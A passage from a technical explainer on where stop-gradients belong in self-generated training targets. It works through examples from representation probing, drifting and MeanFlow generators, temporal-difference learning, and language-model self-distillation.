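The choice of probe affects the result. For the wood texture in Golf, MotionJEPA's error was 0.03 with a six-layer probe but 0.75 with a linear one, so the information was present but hard to extract. A powerful probe can also recover features from an untrained encoder, so its success doesn't prove that the encoder learned them during training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses probes to compare language models with stop-gradients in different places. Models scored best with stop-gradients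 on both the target state and the output layer that turns states into word probabilities.

The data can also make a probe's results misleading. A probe could infer the positions of the bats in Pong from the ball alone if the bats usually followed it, so Karmann and colleagues randomized the starting positions and actions. Zhang and colleagues initially found that a probe explained 86% of the variation in velocity, but only because they had split neighbouring frames of the same episode between the training and test data. The result disappeared when they kept each episode entirely in one set or the other.

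A feature in the encoding may still be lost in prediction. When Karmann and colleagues probed MotionJEPA in Pong, the error for the ball was 0.005 in the encoding of a frame the model had seen and 0.12 in its forecasts five steps ahead. Probe scores also don't determine how well a model plans. In Zhang and colleagues' small models, the motion code correlated less with true velocity for the cart (0.30) than in the other two environments, but planning improved most for the cart when the model could replan along the way.

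## How a model cancels the correction it should learn from

When a training target is the model's own prediction f plus a correction δ, the loss ½(f − sg(f + δ))² has the gradient −δ∇f, so training moves the prediction in the direction of the correction. Without the stop-gradient, f cancels, and the loss becomes ½δ², with gradient δ∇δ. If δ is a fixed number, such as one a human reviewer typed in, this gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. If δ depends on trainable parameters, training shrinks δ in whatever way reduces the loss fastest, which may or may not make the prediction more accurate.

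Any target t can be written as f + δ, where f is the model's prediction and δ = t − f is the correction. The same algebra therefore applies to every target a model generates for itself, including those used to compute temporal-difference errors in reinforcement learning and the revised answers of a language model. The harm depends on how the model can shrink δ other than by improving its prediction.

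### A correction that training can shrink

Suppose the true value is 5, the model's prediction f is 2, and a corrector closes a share k of the gap, so the correction is δ = k(5 − f). With k = 0.5, the correction is 1.5, the target is 3.5, and the loss, half the squared correction, is 1.125. Both f and k are trainable.

With the stop-gradient, the slope of the loss is −1.5 for f and zero for k. Without it, the loss is ½k²(5 − f)², and the slopes are −k²(5 − f) = −0.75 for f and k(5 − f)² = 4.5 for k. Training without the stop-gradient therefore mainly changes the corrector. The table shows the results with a step size of 0.1.

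| | Prediction | k | Loss | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 3 |
| 1 step with the stop-gradient | 2.15 | 0.5 | 1.015 | 2.85 |
| 1 step without | 2.075 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 2.925 |
| 50 steps with the stop-gradient | 4.77 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| 50 steps without | 2.076 | 0 | 0 | 2.924 |

Without the stop-gradient, one step lowers the loss by 99% but the true error by only 2.5%. After a few more steps, k is nearly zero, and the prediction stays near 2.08 because no correction remains to move it.

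The full gradient doesn't always disable the corrector. If the training steps are small, k² and (5 − f)² decrease by equal amounts, so the smaller one reaches zero first. With an initial error of 0.3 instead of 3, the error would vanish and k would end at 0.4. The full gradient can disable the corrector when the error is large, which is when correction is most useful.

Leaving out the stop-gradient is safe if training can't change the corrector. With k fixed at 0.5, the slope for f without the stop-gradient is −0.75 rather than −1.5. The sign is the same, so the prediction still reaches 5, but at half the speed.

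### Two ways to anticipate a correction

A junior weather forecaster whose supervisor revises each forecast before publication can make corrections rare in two ways. The junior can learn to submit the forecast that the supervisor would have published, which leaves little to correct. The junior can also submit forecasts too late for the supervisor to revise them, but then the published forecasts get worse and the junior no longer receives the feedback needed to improve.

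In the numerical example, f = 5 corresponds to the better forecasts and k = 0 to the missing revisions. Either one makes δ and the loss zero, so we can't tell from those values which has happened. One way to check is to save a copy of the corrector before training and apply it to the new predictions. After 50 steps, the saved corrector would add 0.12 to the prediction trained with the stop-gradient and 1.46 to the one trained without it.

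This test depends on the saved corrector, which may miss some errors. Comparing predictions with the truth is more reliable where the truth is available. The stop-gradient protects the corrector from this loss, but not from other loss terms or updates to shared weights.

To improve the corrector, a designer can train it with a separate loss that compares the corrected answer with the truth, ½(5 − (sg(f) + δ))². If f is also held constant inside δ, only k receives a gradient. At k = 0.5 the slope is −4.5, so this loss raises k at the same rate that k fell without the stop-gradient.

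### Drifting models

A recent type of image generator uses a target of the form f + δ directly. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, train a network f that turns noise into an image in one pass, where diffusion models need many. At each training step, they calculate a direction V in which each generated image x should move, and use the loss

‖f(ε) − sg(f(ε) + V(f(ε)))‖²

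where ε is the noise. To find V, the software takes a weighted average of real images, giving nearby ones more weight, and subtracts x. It does the same with generated images and subtracts that result from the first. Real images therefore attract x and generated images repel it. When the two distributions match, attraction and repulsion cancel, and V is zero.

This loss equals the average of ‖V‖². Deng and colleagues explain that they don't backpropagate through V because it depends on the whole distribution of generated images, and differentiating through a distribution is difficult. They cite SimSiam as a precedent for the frozen target. *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (2026) proves that if the loss is multiplied by ½ and the images can move freely, the gradient for each image is exactly −V. When a network generates the images, the gradient is the average of −V∇f. *Drifting Preference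 Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) interprets this as a policy-gradient update, a reinforcement-learning rule that moves outputs in a direction that improves them.

Difficulty isn't the only reason to avoid differentiating through V. Suppose the data consist of the numbers −1 and 1 in equal shares, and the generator outputs −x or x with equal probability. The correct value is x = 1. If the weights fall off with distance as a normal curve of width one, the direction for the output x is

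V(x) = tanh(x) − x·tanh(x²)

V is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so training with the stop-gradient moves x up to 1. But V is also zero at x = 0, where the generator always outputs the average of the data. Without the stop-gradient, training minimizes ½V², which has a minimum at both points. From x = 0.3, where V is 0.26, a step of size 0.1 takes x to 0.326 with the stop-gradient and 0.283 without it. Further steps take x to 1 and 0 respectively. Training without the stop-gradient reaches the correct answer, x = 1, only from starting values above about 0.52.

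A generator at exactly x = 0 would stay there even with the stop-gradient, but any small disturbance would move it away. In two-dimensional tests, Deng and colleagues started a generator with all its outputs in one of the data's two clusters, and training spread the outputs over both.

*On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models* (2026) calls the stop-gradient essential because it makes training move the generator instead of changing the estimate of V. *Kernel-Gradient Drifting Models* (2026) cites a proof by Turan and Ovsjanikov that the method needs the stop-gradient to converge.

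The stop-gradient can't compensate for a badly chosen V. The correction V has to be zero when the distributions match, or training will move the model past the right answer. On ImageNet, Deng and colleagues broke this condition by changing the balance of attraction and repulsion. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the features of a pretrained network; lower is better. The balanced version scored 8.46. Making attraction 1.5 times as strong raised the FID to 41.05, and removing repulsion raised it to 177.14.

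On ImageNet, Deng and colleagues compute V in the feature space of a pretrained encoder, which they keep frozen. Freezing it blocks another way to shrink the correction, since a trainable encoder could give every image the same features. They couldn't get the method to work on ImageNet without a feature encoder. Their largest model reached an FID of 1.54 in one pass.

### MeanFlow and noisy targets

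MeanFlow also generates an image in one pass, but its target contains the network's derivatives instead of its prediction. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (Geng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) starts from flow matching, a method related to diffusion. Flow matching mixes an image x with noise ε to get z = (1 − t)x + tε. As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves from image to noise with velocity v = ε − x. Many image–noise pairs can produce the same z, so the network learns their average velocity. To generate an image, the software starts from noise and follows this velocity backwards in small steps.

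Geng and colleagues instead train a network u(z, r, t) to predict the average velocity along the path between times r and t. Subtracting u(ε, 0, 1) from the noise ε then gives an image immediately. By definition, (t − r)u is the distance covered between r and t. Differentiating it with respect to t gives

u + (t − r)·du/dt = v

where du/dt is the rate at which u changes along the path. This leads to the loss

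‖u − sg(v − (t − r)(v·∂u/∂z + ∂u/∂t))‖²

Geng and colleagues say they use the stop-gradient because earlier methods do and because it avoids the extra computation of differentiating the network's derivatives a second time. With the stop-gradient, computing du/dt adds less than 20% to the training time. They also point out that a network with zero loss would satisfy the equation above. In practice the loss can't reach zero, because v comes from a single random pair and differs from the average velocity.

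Later papers found that this noise makes the stop-gradient necessary for a correct result. In one dimension, let F = z − (t − r)u be the point that the network predicts at time r, and let G be the slope of F with respect to z. If σ² is the variance of the sampled velocity and R is the error that would remain with the true average velocity, the expected loss is

R² + σ²G²

An accurate network makes R zero, but the full gradient can lower the loss further by reducing the slope G. With a smaller slope, different noise inputs give more similar outputs, so the generator loses variety. With the stop-gradient, the noise in the target averages out of the update, and training does not push the slope down.

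The effect can be large. Suppose the data are numbers from a standard normal distribution. The correct one-step generator then returns its noise unchanged. Let s² = t² + (1 − t)² be the variance of z at time t, and let the network map z to g(t)·z/s at time 0. The correct solution is g = 1 at every t. If t is uniformly distributed, the average loss is

∫ (g′² + g²/s⁴) dt

from t = 0 to t = 1, with g fixed at 1 at the start. The term g′² keeps g constant, while g²/s⁴ pulls it toward zero. The lowest loss is 1.39, where g ends at 1/(1 + π/2), or about 0.39. The correct generator scores 2.57. Minimizing the loss directly would therefore produce numbers with only 39% of the correct spread.

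*Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (2026) proves that, without the stop-gradient, the correct solution isn't a stationary point of MeanFlow training. *On Variance Reduction in Learning Mean Flows* (2026) calculates the difference between the gradients with and without the stop-gradient. Part of this difference is proportional to the remaining error, so it disappears at the correct solution, but the rest comes from the variance of the sampled velocity and generally doesn't disappear.

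Shen and colleagues prove that, with the stop-gradient, the correct solution is the only resting point of training, and that idealized training converges to it even though the updates aren't the gradient of any smooth function. At training time τ, the learned map follows the correct path over most of the interval and uses the untrained network for the rest. The untrained share of the interval is e^(−τ), about 5% at τ = 3. This result assumes a model that can represent any function and infinitely small training steps, so it doesn't guarantee success for a real network.

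Improved MeanFlow, a follow-up by Geng and others, removes most of the noise problem by changing the target to

v − (t − r)(u(z, t, t)·∂u/∂z + ∂u/∂t)

The network's own velocity estimate, u(z, t, t), replaces the noisy v in front of the derivative. The remaining noise adds only a constant to the expected loss. Shen and colleagues show that the correct solution is then the only point where training with the stop-gradient comes to rest, and also the only minimum of the expected loss. The method's largest model has an FID of 1.72 on ImageNet, compared with 3.43 for the original, although the two models may differ in other ways.

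### Measured results with and without a stop-gradient

Shen and colleagues tested different stop-gradient placements with two losses on CIFAR-10. Both losses train a network to jump from one time on a path to another, using the network's own velocity estimates. The Eulerian loss requires the end point to stay the same when the starting point moves along the path. The Lagrangian loss requires the end point to move at the estimated velocity when the end time changes. A separate flow-matching loss trains the velocity estimates on the data.

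The original placement for each loss stops only some of the gradients. Shen and colleagues' "slim" placement applies the stop-gradient to everything except a single prediction. The table gives FID averages over three runs.

| Loss | Stop-gradient | 1 generation step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eulerian | none | 34.3 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 64.6 |
| Eulerian | original | 122.0 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 50.0 |
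| Eulerian | slim | 25.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| Lagrangian | none | 291.9 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Lagrangian | original | 25.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| Lagrangian | slim | 47.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 26.9 |

The Lagrangian loss without a stop-gradient failed at one-step generation but came close to the others at 100 steps. Even without a stop-gradient, both losses have a unique minimum at the correct solution, so the objective itself didn't cause the failure. The network evidently didn't reach that minimum for long jumps.

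With the Eulerian loss, the original placement gave worse one-step generation than no stop-gradient, though its results varied widely between runs. The slim placement was the best Eulerian option at every number of steps and used about half the memory of the full gradient. But with the Lagrangian loss, the original placement was better than the slim one for one-step generation. A theorem about resting points therefore doesn't determine which placement gives the best images.

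### Stop-gradients inside a normalized loss

A loss can also cancel its own signal when the software divides it by its size. *EbbFlow* (2026) describes a weighting for MeanFlow that turns the squared error e of each sample into

e / (sg(e) + 0.001)

This keeps samples with large errors from dominating a batch. At e = 1, the slope with respect to e is about 1, but without the stop-gradient it would be about 0.001, because the numerator and denominator would change together. The signal would be weakest for the samples with the largest errors. The loss is about 0.999 in both cases, so the problem would again not show up in its value.

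Deng and colleagues normalize V by dividing it by its root-mean-square size in the batch. With one setting for how fast the weights fall off with distance, the loss then equals 1 at every step, however good the images are, so the full gradient through it, including the normalization, would be exactly zero. The stop-gradient version still learns because its gradient follows the direction of V. In practice they add up the normalized directions from three such settings, so the loss isn't exactly constant, but it is still a poor measure of progress.

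### When gradients through the target are valid

The full gradient is valid if the correction can vanish only at the right answer and random noise doesn't move the minimum. A fixed corrector with k = 0.5 and the expected loss of improved MeanFlow both meet these conditions. The Lagrangian results show that a valid objective can still be hard to train on.

Some methods use a stop-gradient to compute the ordinary gradient of a different loss. Suppose L is a distance between the generated and real distributions, and V = −∂L/∂x is the direction in which moving an image lowers L fastest. Putting this V into the drifting loss with a factor of ½ gives the gradient −V∇f, which is the gradient of L. Minimizing L directly therefore gives the same gradient without a stop-gradient, but minimizing ½‖V‖² does not, and it may have other minima.

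Deng and colleagues' V isn't the gradient of any such L, so this replacement isn't possible for it. *A Unified View of Score-Based and Drifting Models* (2026) compares drifting with a score-matching loss, which matches the directions in which the real and generated distributions become denser. That loss has no stop-gradient and differentiates through the generator's distribution. Its full gradient generally differs from the drifting update, even where the two methods use nearly the same V.

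### Checking the gradient

A programmer can check a stop-gradient by running the loss on a problem small enough to solve by hand. In the example with f = 2, k = 0.5 and a truth of 5, there are four possible placements:

| Placement | Loss | Slope for f | Slope for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole target: ½(f − sg(f + δ))² | 1.125 | −1.5 | 0 |
| None: ½(f − (f + δ))² | 1.125 | −0.75 | 4.5 |
| On the correction only: ½(f − (f + sg(δ)))² | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |
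| On the prediction only: ½(f − (sg(f) + δ))² | 1.125 | −2.25 | 4.5 |

All four have the same loss, but each gives a different pair of slopes. Putting the stop-gradient on the correction alone is an easy mistake because it protects the corrector, but f still cancels and the model learns nothing. For a parameter with no path to the loss, PyTorch may return an empty gradient instead of zero.

For a larger model, the programmer can estimate the slope numerically by changing one parameter slightly and measuring the loss again. This test usually recomputes the target after each change, so it gives the full gradient. Here that is −0.75, which would make a correct stop-gradient look like an error. Shen and colleagues' definition, which uses separate copies of the parameters inside and outside the stop-gradient, shows how to fix the test. The programmer computes the target once, saves it as a number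 and changes only the prediction. With the target held at 3.5, the loss is 1.14005 at f = 1.99 and 1.11005 at f = 2.01. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives −1.5, which matches the slope derived by hand.

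## Value estimates that learn from later estimates

The JAX example of an agent that learns the values of states is a case of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains an estimate to match another estimate made one step later. When the agent moves from a state s to a state s′ and receives a reward r, the target for its value estimate v(s) is r + γv(s′). The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The correction, or TD error, is

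δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

Standard practice puts a stop-gradient on v(s′), so each training step changes the parameters by αδ∇v(s), where α is the step size. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, studied an alternative, the residual-gradient method, which follows the full gradient of ½δ² and changes the parameters by

αδ(∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′))

Observed rewards limit how far the values can drift. A model that gives every state the same value still has an error wherever the rewards differ, so it can't reach zero loss by collapsing, as an encoder can. The full gradient still biases the values, even in problems small enough to solve by hand.

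### The A-split example

In a standard example called A-split, every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. With γ = 1, the true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The model stores a separate number for each state (a, b and c), so it can represent these values exactly.

With the stop-gradient, training pulls b toward 1, c toward 0 and a toward the average of b and c. It therefore ends at the true values. The full gradient minimizes the average squared error per episode:

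L = ½[(b − a)² + (1 − b)²] + ½[(c − a)² + c²]

Setting the three slopes to zero gives a = (b + c)/2, b = (1 + a)/2 and c = a/2. Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives 4a = 1 + 2a, so a = ½, b = ¾ and c = ¼.

| | A | B | C | Squared error, first step | Squared error, second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | ½ | 1 | 0 | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| Full-gradient solution | ½ | ¾ | ¼ | 1/16 | 1/16 | ⅛ |

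The wrong values have half the loss of the true ones. To see why, split the average squared error at a state into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(r + γv(s′))

At A, the first part is (a − (b + c)/2)², which is zero when a equals the average of b and c. The second part is ((b − c)/2)², the variance of the next estimate. Changing a can't reduce this variance, because which way the episode will go can't be predicted at A. But training can reduce it by moving b and c closer together. It's as if a football forecaster made the half-time odds less extreme so that the pre-match odds looked more accurate. The noise term in the original MeanFlow loss causes a similar bias.

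The bias is larger when the reward is further away. If B and C each took ten steps to reach the end instead of one, the total error would be smallest if the rise from ½ to 1 were spread evenly over eleven steps. The value of B would then be about 0.55, although an agent in B is certain to receive the full reward.

### Two independent samples

The bias disappears if training minimizes (E[δ])², the square of the average error, instead of the average of the squared error. At A's true value, (E[δ])² is zero because the errors of +½ and −½ cancel. Researchers call (E[δ])², averaged over states, the mean squared Bellman error.

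Estimating this quantity from experience requires two independent samples of the next state. Suppose a simulator starts from A twice and computes a TD error each time. At the true values, each error is +½ or −½ with equal probability. The product of the two errors is then +¼ or −¼ with equal probability and averages zero, whereas the square of a single error is always ¼.

The gradient needs two samples for the same reason. It is the product of two averages over the next state, one of the error and one of ∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′). Using the same sample for both introduces the variance term. The semi-gradient avoids this problem because ∇v(s) doesn't depend on the next state.

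Drawing a second sample requires returning to the same state, which a simulator can do but a robot that has just dropped a glass can't. If transitions are deterministic, a second sample would be identical to the first, so one is enough. The variance term is then zero, and the residual-gradient method finds the true values if the model can represent them.

Minimizing the Bellman error can still fail when different states have the same features. Suppose episodes start in A1 or A2 with equal probability, A1 always leads to B, and A2 always leads to C. A1 and A2 have the same features, so the model must give them the same value. Every transition is now deterministic, so a second sample from A1 leads to B again. The errors at A1 and A2 no longer cancel out, and minimizing the Bellman error again gives ½ for the starting states, ¾ for B and ¼ for C.

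The model receives the same data in this variant as in A-split, but different values minimize the Bellman error. The model therefore cannot learn the minimizing values from such data, however much it receives. The semi-gradient method reaches values of ½, 1 and 0 in both cases.

### When the semi-gradient diverges

The semi-gradient can also fail by making the values grow without limit. Suppose a model with one parameter w estimates the value of one state as w and the value of the next as 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct answer is w = 0. With γ = 0.9 and w = 10, the prediction is 10 and the target is 18. A semi-gradient step of size 0.1 raises w to 10.8, which also raises the target to 19.4. After 50 steps, w is about 470. The residual-gradient method lowers w to 9.36 in the first step and to about 0.4 after 50.

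This happens because the model trains only on the first transition. If it also trained on the second, where the episode ends without a reward, that transition would pull w down five times as strongly as the first pushes it up. The values diverge only if the data contain the second transition less than a fifth as often as the first. An agent learning from its own current behaviour sees both equally often, since every visit to the first state leads to the second. This balance may be missing in off-policy learning, where an agent learns about one way of acting from data produced by another.

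Researchers call the combination of off-policy data, approximate values and targets built from the model's own estimates the "deadly triad". *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) notes that TD updates, like the stop-gradient updates for encoders, aren't the gradient of any objective. It also identifies a second source of instability in nonlinear networks, which can cause divergence even without off-policy data. By contrast, *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that residual-gradient methods converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with nonlinear networks and off-policy data.

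*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves that noisy semi-gradient training of very wide two-layer networks converges if the network approaches its current target faster than its own changes move the target. The proof also assumes continuous time and averages over all data, so it doesn't guarantee convergence for a network of ordinary size.

Baird also proposed a compromise that gives the target's gradient a weight η between 0 and 1. In the one-parameter example, w shrinks only if η is above about 0.56. In A-split, an η of 0.6 gives B a value of 0.81 instead of 1. So a weight just large enough to prevent divergence in one problem causes considerable bias in the other.

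### Gradient-TD methods

Gradient-TD methods are designed to combine the stability of a true gradient with the correct answer in A-split. *Revisiting a Design Choice in Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* describes the original method, from 2008, as the first solution to the deadly triad. The methods train a second model, h(s), to predict the average TD error in each state. Because h averages over many visits, they don't need two samples from the same visit.

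Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, explain the derivation using the identity

x² = max over h of (2xh − h²)

The maximum is at h = x. Applying the identity to the average error in each state replaces the squared average with an expression that contains δ only once, so a single sample is enough. If h can be any function, the result is the Bellman error. If h has a limited form, the result is a projected Bellman error, which counts only the errors h can represent.

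The simplest method, GTD2, changes the value parameters by

αh(s)(∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′))

This is the residual-gradient update with h(s) in place of δ. At the true values in A-split, h(A) is zero, so the update doesn't pull the values of B and C together. In the variant with two starting states, A1 and A2 have the same features, so h averages their errors to zero as well. Gradient-TD therefore finds the right values there too, which drawing two samples from each state couldn't do.

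A second method, TDC, uses δ where GTD2 uses h for the prediction's part of the gradient:

α(δ∇v(s) − h(s)γ∇v(s′))

The first term is the ordinary semi-gradient update. The second term sends a gradient into the target, but in proportion to the average error instead of the error on one transition. In the one-parameter example, h settles at 0.8w if it learns quickly, and w shrinks at the same rate as with the residual-gradient method.

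A third method, TDRC, adds a penalty of strength β that pulls h toward zero. At β = 0, TDRC is identical to TDC, and as β grows it approaches the semi-gradient, so β works like an adjustable stop-gradient. Elelimy and colleagues report that β = 1 worked well in several earlier studies. But the penalty can remove the stability that motivated the method. In the one-parameter example, β = 1 halves h to 0.4w, and w grows again, though much more slowly than with the plain semi-gradient.

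### A stop-gradient is not a target network

DQN, a method that learned to play Atari games from the screen, made target networks standard in deep reinforcement learning. It estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and computes the target as

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

where θ⁻ is an older copy of the network's weights θ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how DQN replaces the copy with the current weights after a fixed number of steps. Other methods use a moving-average target, as *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) explains.

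Like BYOL's moving-average target, the copy blocks the gradient and adds a delay, whereas a plain stop-gradient only blocks the gradient. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the purpose of the delay. When one network produces both the prediction and the target, each update changes both at once, which can lead to divergence.

The delay turns training into two nested loops. According to *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), the inner loop fits the network to a frozen target, and the outer loop replaces the target. In the one-parameter example with w = 10, the inner loop raises w to the frozen target of 18. The next two copies give targets of 32.4 and 58.3. The target network makes each inner loop stable, but the values still diverge.

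*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that infer an agent's goals from recorded behaviour. It argues that a target network stabilizes training without changing the end result, and it recommends minimizing the Bellman error directly, with a correction for the bias that single samples cause. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, however, warns that networks trained on this objective tend to overfit the states and actions they are trained on and generalize poorly.

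| Method | Weights that compute the target | Gradient through the target |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | delayed copy | none |
| PQN | current weights | none |
| Residual gradient | current weights | full, scaled by the error on one transition |
| TDC | current weights | scaled by the predicted average error |

### Dropping the target network but keeping the stop-gradient

Gallici and colleagues' PQN computes its targets with the current weights. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), which uses PQN as a test case, states that gradients pass only through the prediction. PQN also drops DQN's replay buffer, a large store of past experience, and learns from many copies of the environment running in parallel.

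PQN relies for stability on layer normalization, which rescales the values in a hidden layer separately for each input. Gallici and colleagues show how this limits off-policy divergence. Suppose a small change in the parameters changes the prediction by u and the next estimate by m. Apart from the effects of nonlinearity, training is stable if the average of γmu − u² is negative for every such change. In the one-parameter example, u = 1 and m = 2, so γmu − u² is 0.8 and the values diverge.

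Layer normalization limits the length of the last hidden layer's output to about one for every input. If only the final weights change, by a total of one unit, m can't exceed about one, and γmu − u² can't exceed γ²/4. This bound is still positive, but a small penalty on the final weights can cancel it. Gallici and colleagues prove that TD learning with this penalty and layer normalization converges if the network is wide enough. They assume that the parameters stay within fixed bounds and that the step size shrinks over time.

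They tested the idea on Baird's counterexample, a small problem that makes ordinary off-policy TD learning diverge. Layer normalization and the penalty together stabilized learning, mostly because of the normalization. In all their other experiments, layer normalization alone was enough.

On a sample of ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO, a method that trains a policy alongside a value estimate, and took 1 hour while PPO took 2.5. On the full set of 57 games, PQN reached human-level scores in 40. It matched the median score of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, using more frames of play but about one fiftieth of the computing time. These Atari results average only three runs per game. In Craftax, a survival game, PQN scored 16% and PPO scored 15.3%.

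PQN's targets combine observed rewards over several steps with later value estimates, in a balance set by λ. The best setting, λ = 0.65, clearly beat λ = 0, where the target uses one observed reward and then the network's own estimate. Adding a replay buffer of a million experiences gave the same final score but took about six times as long. Layer normalization improved the Atari scores, while batch normalization could lower them. None of these tests let gradients reach the target, so they show that training can work without the delay but don't show that it can work without the stop-gradient.

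*On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates why batch normalization hurt PQN's performance. PQN uses the same weights to act, predict and compute targets, but on different sets of inputs, so the averages used for normalization can differ between these tasks. The paper varies these averages separately for acting and for computing targets. *φTD* (2026) uses PQN's training procedure to learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of its average. Several versions of φTD performed about as well as PQN, and some scored higher in certain environments.

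### Gradient-TD in deep networks

Most work on gradient-TD used small linear models until Elelimy and colleagues extended it to deep networks with targets that span several steps. Their Gradient PPO replaces PPO's value training with TDRC and adds a second network for h. PPO normally computes its targets once and reuses them for several passes through a batch of experience. Gradient PPO recomputes them after every update because it needs their current gradients. It still runs as fast as PPO because it processes the states in parallel.

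Elelimy and colleagues compared Gradient PPO with PPO on four simulated walking and running tasks, with 30 runs each. Gradient PPO did clearly better on Ant and HalfCheetah and about the same on the other two. The comparison favours Gradient PPO somewhat, because they tuned Gradient PPO's learning rates and λ but used the usual defaults for PPO. The versions of Gradient PPO with TDC and GTD2 did markedly worse than the one with TDRC, which has a penalty that pulls it back toward the semi-gradient.

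Their second method, QRC(λ), learns from each experience once and then discards it, which suits robots and other devices with little memory. In all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, it beat both a standard semi-gradient method, Q(λ), and StreamQ, a recent method for the same setting. The comparison with Q(λ) is more informative because Elelimy and colleagues tuned QRC(λ) and Q(λ) in the same way but used StreamQ's published settings. They note that nobody has yet proved that TDC converges with nonlinear networks or verified the guarantees for their multi-step versions of TDC and TDRC.

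*Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning* (Vincent, 2026) extended gradient-TD to full Atari games. The method trains a chain of value functions in parallel. Each learns to match a target computed from the one before it, and gradients also flow through these moving targets. Vincent reports that its learning speed is competitive with semi-gradient methods and that no earlier gradient-TD method had shown this on Atari.

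## Language models that learn from their own improved answers

A language model often answers better with help, such as an error message from a failed program or a worked solution. Several training methods from 2026 use the same model as a teacher, which receives the question and the help, and as a student, which receives only the question. Training moves the student toward the teacher, so that the model answers as well without the help. As in TD learning, the target depends on the parameters being trained.

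In the usual procedure, on-policy self-distillation, only the student generates an answer. The software then runs the model over that answer twice, with and without the help in the input, and records the next-token probabilities at each position. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

### If the teacher can move

Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9. If we treat these as independently adjustable numbers p and q with the loss ½(p − q)², the full gradient moves them toward each other equally, and they meet at 0.6. If the teacher is fixed, the student rises to 0.9.

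A model with shared weights can do worse than 0.6. Let b be its log-odds for the right answer without help, and c the amount that the help adds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so b is −0.85 and c is 3.04. The squared error between student and teacher is

½(b − (b + c))² = ½c²

The full gradient leaves b unchanged and shrinks c to zero, so the model stops using the help. The teacher's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, which matches the student's, and the student learns nothing.

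With a stop-gradient on the teacher, b rises and c stays the same. The teacher's log-odds also include b, so they rise too and stay 3.04 above the student's. When the student's probability reaches 0.9, the teacher's is 0.995, and both continue toward 1. The same happens to a wrong answer if the help makes it even slightly more likely. A stop-gradient therefore prevents the model from discarding the help, but it doesn't prevent the model's confidence from growing toward certainty.

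### Three self-distillation methods

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, train models on feedback about their own attempts. For a programming task, the help is the output of a failed run or an earlier attempt that succeeded. If S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, the loss is the sum over positions of

KL(S ‖ sg(T))

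The gradient raises or lowers the probability of each possible token according to ln(T/S). In the example above, that logarithm is +1.10 for the right answer and −1.95 for the alternative.

Hübotter and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient keeps the teacher from moving toward the student and ignoring the feedback. *DemoPSD* (2026) gives the same reason. This argument is based on the form of the loss, like the calculation with b and c, not on an experiment.

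*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher an expert's demonstration as help, and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives it a worked solution to a maths problem. Both hold the teacher constant when calculating the gradient.

| Method | Help | Loss at each token | Teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | feedback or a successful attempt | KL(S ‖ sg(T)), or a symmetric version for stability | moving average, or a blend with the initial teacher |
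| Shenfeld and colleagues | expert demonstration | KL(S ‖ sg(T)) in the derivation; KL(sg(T) ‖ S) worked best | moving average |
| Zhao and colleagues | worked solution | KL(sg(T) ‖ S), with a cap on each token's contribution | frozen at the start |

With a fixed teacher, both directions of the divergence reach zero when S equals T, but they weight errors differently. KL(T ‖ S) is large when the student assigns low probability to a token to which the teacher assigns high probability, and KL(S ‖ T) is large in the reverse case. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. After 50 training steps, accuracy had risen from 36.7% to 43.9% with KL(T ‖ S), but only to 37.5% with KL(S ‖ T).

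Each token's contribution is limited because the student and teacher can differ more on stylistic words, such as those that connect steps of reasoning, than on the mathematics. Without the limit, these words dominated training and accuracy eventually collapsed.

All three methods improved on their starting models. Hübotter and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 27.9% to 48.8% on 131 recent programming problems. GRPO, a standard method that rewards whole answers, reached 41.2%. Zhao and colleagues raised the average score of their smallest model on three maths competitions from 37.1% to 42.5% in 100 steps, while GRPO's best result was 37.7%. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 61.8% to 63.4%, while GRPO's best was 64.0%.

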